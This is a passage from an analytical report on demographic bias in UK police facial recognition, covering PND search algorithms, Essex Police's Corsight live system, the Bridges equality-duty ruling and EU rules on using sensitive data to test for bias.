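Cognitec complained instead that the PND was using a 2020 version of its software. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, published by Biometric Update, quotes the company's claim that several later upgrades had made the software more accurate and much less biased. NIST's results partly support this. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst group, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one from 2024. An upgrade might have let police raise the threshold without losing so many leads.

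### A separate threshold for each group

Police could also have kept the old algorithm and set a stricter threshold only for the groups with many false positives. NPL's figures allow a rough test of this option.

| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.85 | Separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.85 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.85 |
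| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 0.85 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.80 |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 0.80 |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.80 |

With the thresholds in the last column, the highest FPIR falls from 9.9% to 1.2%, and no group's TPIR is below 98%. A threshold of 0.85 for everyone would reduce false positives just as well, but the system would miss 4.7% of Black men instead of 1.1%. On these photographs, separate thresholds make both error rates nearly equal across groups, with few additional misses.

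Separate thresholds for each group would be hard to apply because police don't know who is in the probe. An operator or another algorithm would have to guess the person's sex and ethnicity from a picture that may be blurred, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. NPL also published no separate rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, and the table has no threshold for them.

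One way to avoid the guessing is to set the threshold by the person in the custody image, since custody records include sex and ethnicity. A Black woman in the database would become a candidate only if her score reached 0.85, whoever was in the probe image. This would protect the people whom a false match harms. But NPL reported its rates by the group of the person in the probe image, so this approach would need new measurements.

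Equal error rates per search would not give demographic groups equal risks. The chance that an innocent person in the database becomes a candidate depends on the threshold and on how often police search for people who look similar. Matches would also not be equally trustworthy across groups, because the share that are correct depends on each group's base rate, as in Chouldechova's proof.

The most fundamental objection to separate thresholds is that police would apply a different standard of likeness to people because of their race or sex. Supporters can reply that a single threshold already treats the groups differently, since the same score is weaker evidence of identity for a Black woman than for a white man. An opponent can accept that and still object to the state sorting suspects by race, particularly when the evidence comes from a test that used good photographs and included only 60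 Black women. A court might also regard the sorting as discrimination, even if it made the error rates more equal.

A stricter threshold can also harm the group it is meant to protect. Police use the PND to identify missing and dead people as well as suspects. If a missing Black woman has a custody image, a higher threshold for Black women makes the search less likely to find her. An operator could avoid this by setting the threshold according to the purpose of the search, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race.

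### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office is addressing the problem with a new algorithm from Idemia, one of the few companies whose search algorithms largely avoided demographic differences in false positives in NIST's 2019 study. Idemia won an open competition to supply a new national matching service, and the Home Office budgeted £3.9 million to develop it. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the algorithm with the same volunteers and numbers of searches, and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

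On Idemia's own scale, the highest score in the non-mated searches was 3,051, and the lowest score for the right person in the mated searches was 3,981. Any threshold between the two gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group, so error rates do not differ between groups.

Outside that range, the differences reappear. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for white women. At 7,727, where the overall TPIR was 95%, the algorithm missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. These gaps are much smaller than Cognitec's, but they suggest that Black women would be affected first if real searches were harder than the test.

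A Home Office spokesperson said the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", which is a weaker claim than it sounds. NPL counts a system as equitable if the groups don't differ, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if it has no consequences for the people concerned. A given difference is less likely to be statistically significant in a small test than in a large one. The difference between 9.1% and 3.2% wasn't significant with 60 Black women and 82 white women, though a real difference of that size would matter a good deal.

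The perfect result may not fully carry over to a larger database or poorer photographs. The larger database is perhaps the smaller worry. In the test, Idemia's overall FPIR fell from 10% at a threshold of 1,860 to 1% at 2,343, a tenfold drop over about 480 points. If this trend continued, the FPIR at 3,500 would be about 0.004% with 180,000 images and 0.4% with 19 million. This is a rough extrapolation, but it leaves some room for error. Poor photographs are harder to allow for, because they would push some mated scores below 3,981, perhaps far below. Police would then have to choose again between missing people and lowering the threshold into the range where the groups differ.

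In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the recommended settings on NPL's results and other evidence, and to monitor accuracy and equity in use. It leaves later changes to the settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy", which is how the 2024 reversal came about.

The new service may also be used to identify people in the street, which carries different risks. Some forces already let officers photograph a person and search for the face from a phone. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that Merseyside Police had this capability on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, and that West Yorkshire Police was working with the Home Office to equip its own officers. A false match in these searches affects the person in front of the officer, as with Mobile Fortify. The photographs would usually be better than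 security camera frames, so a stricter threshold would lose fewer correct matches.

The Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the algorithm in early 2026 and expected to have it in use that year. In March, a member of parliament asked when forces would get it, and the minister first pointed to an inspection of how police use face searches (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026).

### What the inspectors found

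The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report in November 2026. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were using Cognitec's during the inspection.

The inspectors' most important findings concern the human checks that police had relied on in their defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. Some acted on a match without enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied on it too heavily and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces. NPL had left the operators out of its test, so this is the best public evidence on whether they correct the algorithm's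 errors. It shows that police can't treat the checks as a reason to ignore the false positive rate, although it doesn't show how often the operators fail.

According to the vendor blog CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the same inspection found that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted matches as the NPCC did, that share was up from 56% before the brief change in 2024. The blog also reports that forces didn't always log their searches. Without a log, a person who becomes a suspect through a false match may never learn why, and nobody can count such cases by ethnic group.

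Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the NPCC, said that police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that treating matches as evidence greatly increases the risk of arresting innocent people for crimes in towns they have never visited. Because the PND is national, a search can return a lookalike who lives far from the crime. That distance is one of the easier things for an investigator to check.

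The inspectors also called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week earlier, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government had announced plans for a statute and a new independent body that would monitor compliance and enforce standards. If the body's powers extended to thresholds, it could require police to publish the threshold they use and, before changing it, to show how many correct and wrong matches each group would gain or lose.

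## Essex Police: two tests of one live system

Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera, whereas a search of the Police National Database starts with a photograph of one unidentified person. Cameras on a marked van film passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an officer gets an alert if a score reaches the threshold. Essex Police has used this method since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight and a threshold of 55 out of 100.

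Two teams tested Corsight's software at that threshold and got different results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89%. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge found that it identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The teams also disagreed about whether the software treats Black and white people equally.

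### How the two tests worked

NPL replayed video from five live police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. The crowds on those days included the 401 volunteers whose photographs NPL also used to test the PND algorithm. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on their badge each time, so NPL had a record of all 3,988 walks, including any on which the software never detected a face. NPL ran the video once against a watchlist of the volunteers and about 180,000 custody images to measure TPIR, and once against the custody images alone to measure FPIR.

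The police had made the recordings for an earlier NPL test of NEC's live software. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted in 2023 that group differences in that test were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. The differences were larger at lower thresholds. Essex Police later wrote that it would set its system "at 0.6 or above" to get equal false positive rates. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure was for NEC's algorithm. Corsight's software scores faces on a different scale.

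In February 2025, the Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnic origins past Essex Police's own camera vans during a real deployment in Chelmsford. Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026) writes in *Equality impact assessment* that the researchers wanted to see how often the system recognised people they knew were there, and how often it flagged people it should not have. They also looked at whether obstructed faces explained any group differences.

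### Why one test found 89% and the other about half

Both figures are for a threshold of 55. A small difference in how the threshold worked in practice would not explain the gap, because raising it from 55 to 63 in NPL's test lowered TPIR only from 89% to 83%.

The watchlist is also an unlikely cause. A longer list makes it harder for the right person to rank first, but NPL's list was about 90 times as long as Essex's usual list of about 2,000 images. If the Cambridge list was anywhere near Essex's usual size, it should have been easier for the right person to rank first there than in NPL's test.

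The two tests may have used different versions of the software. NPL tested a version called Apollo 4, and Jennings dates that work to May 2025, three months after the walks in Chelmsford. His summary of the Cambridge test gives no version number. Essex Police describes both studies as tests of the algorithm it uses, but a supplier can update an algorithm without changing its name.

The remaining difference is the images, which probably account for much of the gap. NPL's volunteers walked on bright, sunny days, and staff had asked them not to look down at their phones. Their reference photographs met the police standard for custody images and were taken on the same day as the walks, so nobody had aged or changed their hair. The Cambridge actors walked in February, past different cameras with different settings. After the force paused its deployments, Corsight made it easier to manage settings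 for individual cameras, for example when one is fitted with a wide lens.

Conditions also mattered within NPL's own test. TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus, a statistically significant difference, and in Oxford Street alone it varied from 84% to 91% within a week. But this range of nine percentage points, across five summer days, is far smaller than the 38-point gap between the two tests. Running the Chelmsford video through the software version NPL tested would show how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the images.

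Before Essex bought the system, Corsight also supplied a result from a 2022 trial by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which Corsight's algorithm matched 99.8% of people overall. That figure would have overestimated how many wanted people the vans would find by a factor of about two. The Cambridge figure is the best guide of the three to Essex's system in early 2025, because it comes from the force's own cameras on Essex streets.

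### Whom the system recognised most often

The table gives NPL's results at the threshold Essex uses and at a looser one, with the watchlist of 180,000 images.

| Group | TPIR at 55 | TPIR at 45 | FPIR at 55 | FPIR at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89% | 94% | 0.00% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 92% | 95% | 0.22% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 88% | 94% | 0.83% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 94% | 97% | 0.20% | 1.76% |
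| White women | 89% | 92% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| White men | 86% | 92% | 0.00% | 0.23% |

At 55, the software found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. NPL did not consider the differences in TPIR between the six groups statistically significant. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large 15% of the time, and the usual convention requires less than 5%.

The Cambridge researchers found a significant difference in the same direction. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, the system would identify about ten more of the Black people. *Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that Black people were 31% more likely than white people to be identified, and men 14% more likely than women. With an average TPIR of 50.7%, a relative difference of 31% would be a gap of about 14 percentage points, not ten,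 so the two accounts agree only roughly.

The two studies may well have measured the same effect under different conditions, although the force has presented their results as a disagreement. Suppose mated scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the curve for Black people lies a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the images are poor enough that the system finds 48% of white people, it finds 58% of Black people, a gap of ten points. If better images raise everybody's scores until the system finds 88% of white people, it finds 92% of Black people. The gap shrinks to about four points because few scores in either group are then close to the threshold.

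NPL measured 87.6% for white volunteers and 90.8% for Black volunteers, a gap of 3.2 points. Given the size of the test, the true gap could plausibly be from about −1 to 7 points. An effect as large as the one in Chelmsford would fit these results, but NPL had too few volunteers to detect it reliably.

NPL's choice of statistical test also matters because comparing all six groups at once makes a difference between one pair harder to detect. Its standard errors imply that, for Black men and white men taken alone, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Multiplying that probability by 15, to allow for the number of possible pairs, still gives a figure below 5%. NPL's conclusion that the six groups showed no significant variation is correct for the test it ran, but too weak to support a claim that the software recognises Black men and white men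 equally well.

Differences between filming days also complicate the comparison. More of the Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the Piccadilly Circus day with the highest TPIR, than on any other date. TPIR that day was about six points above the average for the other four days. If half the Black volunteers and a quarter of the white ones had attended then, the day alone would produce a gap of about 1.5 points between them, nearly half of the 3.2 points NPL measured. But TPIR may also have been higher that day partly because more of the volunteers were Black. NPL acknowledges the overlap but does not give results by ethnicity within each day, which would help to separate the effects of day and ethnicity.

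### Whether a higher correct rate can be unfair

Face recognition worked better on Black people than on white people here, the reverse of the usual complaint. The objection is that the benefit goes to the police. If 100 Black and 100 white people wanted for the same offence walked past the vans, officers might catch 58 of the Black people and 48 of the white people. Bland made this argument to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and said of the difference, "To me, that warrants further investigation."

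The opposing view is that nobody on the watchlist has a right to avoid identification. On this view, a Black suspect whom the system correctly identifies is no worse off because it missed a white one, and the miss is simply a failure to catch someone. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* calls false identification "the central national concern" about the technology and stresses that neither study found the algorithm flagging innocent people excessively. Some people on a watchlist are missing or at risk, and they benefit from a higher true positive identification rate (TPIR).

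The police are right that this inequality does not put innocent people under suspicion, but they have to treat guilty people equally too. A force would need a reason to knowingly send more officers after Black suspects than after white suspects wanted for the same offences, and it also needs a reason to use a camera that has the same effect. The Public Sector Equality Duty also legally requires British public bodies to consider how their practices affect people of different races, sexes and ages. The disparity matters more if police are already more willing to put Black people on the list, because the two effects multiply.

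The Cambridge researchers recommended lowering the threshold. In NPL's data, lowering it from 55 to 45 would narrow the TPIR gap between Black men and white men from eight points to five. It would also make false alerts six times as frequent for Black women, while white women would still have none. The change would therefore make the treatment of suspects more equal but the treatment of people who are not suspects less equal. Better images should narrow the TPIR gap without adding false alerts, since they raise mated scores and, in the blur experiments by Bhatta and colleagues, hardly affected non-mated scores.

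### Seven false alerts from three people

NPL judged the software equitable at 55 partly because false alerts did not differ significantly between groups. That finding rests on seven false alerts, and a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man set off all of them. The false alert rate averaged 0.83% across the 60 Black women, so the one woman must have set off a false alert on about half of her walks. She therefore accounts for five of the seven, and the two men for one each.

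Black volunteers made up 28% of the total and had six of the seven false alerts. Five of those six were for the same woman, probably because she resembles somebody in the custody images, so it is better to count people than alerts. Two of the three people with false alerts were Black, and if race made no difference, the chance of at least two would be about 19%. Treating the seven alerts as independent would put the chance of at least six at about 0.2%, which probably overstates the evidence of bias.

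NPL calculated each volunteer's false alert rate, averaged these rates within each group and compared the averages, so it did not count repeated walks by one volunteer as different people. If ethnicity made no difference to the false alert rate, differences at least as large as those observed would still arise by chance 24% of the time. NPL was right not to report a difference on this evidence, and it notes that there were too few alerts to reveal one.

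The step from there to "equitable" is much harder to justify. At a threshold of 50, ten people set off 21 false alerts, and the differences between groups were significant. At 40, the FPIR was 7.0% for Black volunteers and 0.3% for white volunteers. NPL also found that the FPIR roughly halves each time the threshold rises by 3.5 points. Black volunteers had an FPIR of 1.71% at 50, so on this trend it would be about 0.64% at 55. The measured rate was 0.54%. The results at 55 are therefore much as one would expect if the group difference continued, and the main change was that false alerts became too rare to compare.

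A test would need about 600 Black volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one NPL measured at 55. NPL's test had 111. The estimate of 600 is rough because it depends heavily on one woman.

Under the procedure that Essex Police (2026) adopted in April, the threshold should normally be at or above the value at which nobody has detected bias. A smaller test is less likely to detect bias, so a force could justify a lower threshold under this rule by recruiting fewer volunteers. A better rule would set a maximum false alert rate for each group and require enough data to show that every group's rate is below it.

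### False alerts on a shorter watchlist

No British force has used a live watchlist of 180,000 images. NPL chose that size to produce enough errors to study, then scaled the results down. When false alerts are rare, a list c times as long gives about c times as many:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T).

The overall false alert rate of 0.17% becomes 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700, for a watchlist of 18,000 images, and 1 in 57,000 for one of 1,800. This is the same simple calculation as in the watchlist experiments. It assumes that comparisons are separate and that the shorter list has the same mix of people as the longer one. A third of NPL's custody images showed Black people. If Essex's lists contain a smaller share, Black passers-by should have fewer false alerts than the scaled figures suggest. The force can't correct for this because it does not normally record the demographic makeup of its watchlists.

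Essex Police confuses the two list sizes on its website. It puts the likelihood of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equates this to fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure is for NPL's list of 180,000, and the one in 57,000 figure is for a list of 1,800.

NPL then applied a limit from national police guidance, which suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. Even where groups differed significantly, NPL called the software equitable if the FPIR for the worst-affected group, Black women, was below that limit.

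| Threshold | Black women's FPIR, 18,000 images | NPL's verdict | Black women's FPIR, 1,800 images | NPL's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.267% | Not equitable | 0.027% | Equitable |
| 45 | 0.502% | Not equitable | 0.051% | Equitable |
| 40 | 1.024% | Not equitable | 0.103% | Not equitable |

The same software at the same threshold can therefore pass or fail depending on the length of the list. This is reasonable because a passer-by cares about the chance of being stopped, and a shorter list reduces it. But "equitable" then means that no group has too many false alerts, even if some groups have many more than others. The software passes at a threshold of 45 with 1,800 images on the list, although Black women's false alert rate is about 22 times white men's.

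At a threshold of 55, the scaled rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 11,000 with Essex's usual 2,000. The rate for the larger watchlist only just meets the limit, and because it is based on one woman, the true rate could easily exceed it. The rate for the smaller watchlist is well within the limit, so Essex's short watchlists protect passers-by more than the "equitable" verdict does.

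The limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces is generous. Since the restart, a typical Essex deployment has scanned about 16,000 faces and produced about eight alerts. A system running exactly at the limit would add 16 false alerts to those eight, so two-thirds of the people officers approached would have been misidentified.

### Six false alerts in Chelmsford

The Cambridge researchers recorded six false positives, four of which involved Black actors. Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%), and the researchers thought the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but called the finding suggestive, not conclusive, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

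If the six alerts are independent and each has a 23.8% chance of involving a Black person, the probability of at least four is

15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ ≈ 3.2%.

The 3.2% chance is below 5%, but each actor was observed about 12 times on average, so one person could have set off several alerts, as with NPL's seven. If one Black actor set off all four alerts for Black people and two other people set off one each, only three people were involved, and the chance that at least one of three would be Black is 56%. If two of four people were Black, the chance of at least two is 24%. The 3.2% figure is reasonable only if six different people were involved. Wilding and Booth describe six people, whereas the passage in Briefly refers to six identifications. The imbalance could also reflect a watchlist with many Black people on it, as the watchlist experiments suggest.

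If every observation could have produced a false positive and all six occurred at a threshold of 55, the rate would be six in 2,251, or 1 in 375, well above the national limit. That is probably too pessimistic, because Jennings writes that the researchers thought the force could safely lower its threshold and still avoid false positives, which would make little sense if there had been six at 55. Some or all may have come from lower settings. He also states in his summary that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications, without mentioning the four out of six.

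### The pause and the restart

Essex stopped its live deployments after 26 August 2025 and has given differing reasons. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the force paused because of the potential bias in the Cambridge results (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*). Jennings also gives a more immediate cause, three false alerts in nine days. Both may have contributed.

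Those three alerts and an earlier one in October 2024 are the only false alerts the force recorded before the pause. Two involved tiny image files that the system should have rejected. The third had a reference image of reasonable quality and a score of 55.19, and the person officers stopped looked very similar to the person on the list. The fourth, which involved a missing child, had a side-view reference image and a score of 75.46.

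That score is far above those of the false alerts in NPL's test, none of which exceeded 61. NPL's reference images were all frontal portraits, so its test could not show how the system would score a side view. Raising the threshold to 63, at which NPL found no false alerts, would have prevented the 55.19 alert but not this one.

Critics had complained for some time that Essex was relying on other people's tests. According to Computer Weekly, Corsight had told the force that NIST found Corsight's algorithm to have the smallest demographic differences of any NIST had tested, but NIST held no data to support the figures. Essex had tried the system on its own officers in July 2024 and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45, so Big Brother Watch went slightly too far in accusing the force of deploying a system it had not tested. Such a trial can show that the equipment works, but it's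 a poor way to look for rare errors in particular groups.

During the pause, Corsight altered the algorithm to reduce the difference in TPIR. The force also raised the minimum width of a live face from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist. The higher minimum for live faces should prevent some false alerts, but the system will ignore more people who stay far from the camera. According to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the force believes the update corrected the problem. The Cambridge test did not cover the system with these changes and, if Jennings's date is right, neither did NPL's.

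Essex also consulted the county's data ethics committee, which advised it not to favour one report over the other. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would then miss more of the dangerous offenders. The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026.

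### No false alerts in 353,000 faces

By late July, Essex Police had scanned more than 353,000 faces since the restart without a false alert, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) adds that the 22 deployments produced 173 alerts and that officers intervened 143 times.

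The true false alert rate could be above zero even though the test produced no false alerts. If that rate is r and the scans are independent, the chance of no false alerts in n scans is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3 ÷ n, or 1 in 118,000 here. The limit would be somewhat higher if the same people walked past repeatedly, but the overall rate would still be far below 1 in 1,000.

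The system also produced few false alerts in earlier deployments. Jennings counts four in 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments, or about 1 in 650,000. At NPL's overall rate, scaled to a list of 2,000, that many faces should have produced about 50 false alerts. The force's website gives "more than 108,000 faces" for the same 76 deployments, but this can't be right if the deployments were of similar size, because the one in October 2024 alone scanned 39,401.

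The crowd's racial makeup is one likely reason for the shortfall. Only 42% of NPL's volunteers were white, and the white volunteers had no false alerts at a threshold of 55, so the overall rate would be much lower in a mostly white town.

Essex Police has published no group totals for the people its cameras scan, so this example uses an invented figure. If 5% of the 353,000 faces belonged to Black people, that would be about 17,650 faces. With no false alerts among them, the upper limit on the false alert rate for Black passers-by would be 1 in 5,900, twenty times the overall limit. NPL's rate for Black volunteers, scaled to 2,000 images, is about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, we would expect about one false alert among 17,650 faces, with a 35% chance of seeing none. The lack of false alerts is therefore consistent with an algorithm that treats everyone alike, but also with one whose false alerts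 fall almost entirely on Black people.

The count can also leave out officers' mistakes. For 16 deployments up to mid-June, Essex Police lists 145 alerts, none of them incorrect, but one "incorrect intervention". The force doesn't explain on its website what happened. Officers may have acted on a correct alert and approached the wrong person.

The logs also cannot show whether the difference in TPIR has gone. Essex Police examined the outcomes of its earlier deployments and found no disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest, and it now reviews outcomes every quarter. But these records include only people the system flagged, not wanted people it missed. If all 173 alerts since April were for different people, the same alerts could mean that about 194 people on the watchlists walked past, based on NPL's TPIR, or about 341, based on the Cambridge figure.

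This uncertainty also affects the choice of threshold. Taylor calculated from NPL's results that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise TPIR by 1.7 points and FPIR by 0.23 points, and he doubted that this was worthwhile. The FPIR figure is for a list of 180,000. On a list of 2,000, the increase would be about one false alert per 39,000 faces, or nine in 353,000, while the gain in TPIR would stay the same and find three to six more wanted people. But Essex has had less than a tenth of the false alerts that NPL's rates predict, so the actual number of extra false alerts might be less than one. The gain in TPIR may also be larger if the cameras still miss half the wanted people who pass them. Essex could measure it by sending actors past the vans again, with the updated software and enough people from each group.

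## Using ethnicity, sex and age data in testing

Essex Police can't calculate a false alert rate for Black passers-by, because nobody knows how many of the faces its cameras scanned belonged to Black people. To calculate an error rate for any group, a tester has to know the group of each person who suffered an error and of everyone who could have suffered one. But whoever holds a file that links people's faces to their ethnic origin can use it to pick people out by ethnicity.

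British judges have required police to find out whether their software is biased. EU law allows organisations to use sensitive data for this purpose but usually does not require them to.

### What the equality duty requires

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at large public events. The force used NEC's NeoFace Watch software with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had captured his image twice and took the force to court. He lost in 2019 and appealed. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the cameras lacked a sufficient legal basis, that its data protection assessment was inadequate and that it had not complied with the Public Sector Equality Duty.

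The lower court had dismissed the equality claim because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that a public body doesn't overlook information it ought to consider, so police must look for bias before they have a reason to suspect it, both before they adopt a technology and for as long as they use it. If they lack the relevant information, they must acquire it. The duty requires only reasonable steps, and it governs how a force reaches a decision, not what it decides. The judges therefore declared that the force had not done all it reasonably could to check NEC's software for bias, without ruling that the software was biased.

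South Wales Police argued that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that the force could not tell from this review whether its software was biased.

The force also relied on a statement from a manager at an NEC subsidiary, who said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. The company treated the details as commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without knowing who was in the training data. The court did not accept that a supplier's trade secrets excuse a public body from its own duty. Later evidence suggests that the training data would not have settled the question. When Albiero and colleagues trained an algorithm on equal numbers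 of men and women, women still had worse score distributions. A tester can measure error rates directly without seeing any training data, and the court would have accepted that, since it asked the force to satisfy itself "either directly or by way of independent verification".

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the case as a dispute over whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm, and welcome the court's guidance. A practical argument for placing the burden on the police is that Bridges had no access to the software, the watchlists or the alerts, so he couldn't have run a test himself.

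### Alerts without denominators

The force did have some figures. Police Constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the 290 alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 82% |

"White north European" people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

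The Court of Appeal rejected this because he had counted only people who set off an alert. To check for bias, the force would have needed to know the sex and ethnicity of everyone the cameras scanned. Suppose the cameras scanned 200,000 faces. If half were women's, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) would have been 0.084% for women and 0.124% for men. If only a quarter were women's, it would have been 0.168% for women and 0.083% for men. With the same 208 false alerts, the FPIR was therefore higher for women than for men only if women made up less than about 40% of the faces scanned.

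The last column of the table isn't conclusive either, because it also depends on how many wanted men and wanted women walked past. Many of the women's false alerts also involved just two people on the watchlists, whose generic faces resembled many others. Removing those two might have eliminated much of the difference.

Only about three of the 208 false alerts involved someone who was not "white north European". If people outside this group made up more than 1.5% of the crowds, as they probably did in Cardiff, they had a lower false alert rate than white people. That would not show that the software is unbiased, because the correct alerts suggest that the watchlists were almost entirely white, and people have fewer false matches against a list that contains few members of their own group. The same algorithm could have produced a different result with a more diverse watchlist.

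The totals were missing because, as a privacy safeguard, the system immediately deleted the image and feature vector of any face that matched nobody on the watchlist. The judges accepted that this made it impossible to know who had passed the cameras, but said the software could still have a built-in bias, "which needs to be tested".

"Impossible" may be too strong, because the force kept the ordinary video from its cameras for 31 days. In that time, staff could have recorded the apparent sex and ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by without identifying anyone. A sample of 1,000 faces would give the share of women to within about three percentage points. Staff could then have calculated a rough false alert rate for each group, but not a miss rate, because they would not know who on the watchlist had passed the cameras unnoticed.

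A test with volunteers provides both rates without anyone having to label passers-by by ethnicity, sex or age. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran such a test in 2022 for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police.

### Watchlists that nobody counts

Essex Police commissioned two independent tests, going much further than South Wales Police had. But its check of earlier deployments, like Edgell's review, covered only people who set off an alert.

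Essex Police also doesn't record the demographic makeup of its watchlists, except in occasional detailed reviews. It says officers choose people based on crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. That answers a complaint that officers pick people because of their race. But it doesn't address the concern behind the equality duty, which the Court of Appeal said exists partly because a policy that appears neutral can still affect some groups disproportionately.

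Unlike the totals for the crowd, totals for each list would be easy to obtain, because custody records usually include sex and ethnicity. The force could count the people in each group, keep only the totals, and use them to adjust NPL's results to its own lists. For example, NPL's false alert rate for Black volunteers, scaled to a list of 2,000 images, is about 1 in 17,000, but a third of the images in that test showed Black people. If 10% of the images on an Essex list of the same size showed Black people, and Black passers-by were falsely matched only with those images, the rate for Black passers-by would be about 1 in 57,000.

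### What EU law allows

EU law, including its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't bind British police. The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, according to *EU Digital Laws*, a comparison of EU technology rules. These categories include ethnic origin, and biometric data such as feature vectors when an organisation uses them to identify people. Sex and age are not special categories, but a test that only compares women with men probably still needs an exception because it uses feature vectors.

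Explicit consent is one exception, and a laboratory can obtain it from volunteers. An agency that wants to test on photographs of its own travellers will usually need a different one. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act contained such an exception. It allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop them, to use special categories of personal data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover deployers, meaning organisations that only use a system, or any system outside the high-risk class.

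A few days before Article 10(5) was due to apply in August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader permission, Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. The stated reason is that bias can also arise from what a deployer does and in systems that are not high-risk. The cases above support the point about deployers, because the operator of a face search chooses the threshold and the watchlist.

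The conditions are the same for everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
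- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

The permission covers correcting bias as well as measuring it. In 2019, when NIST announced its study of demographic differences, Patrick Grother said that more diverse training data might make results more equal, "should it be possible for developers to use such data". Article 4a may allow some developers to use it, but they would have to delete the data, which would limit how long they could keep the photographs for training later versions.

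### Whether border authorities can use the permission

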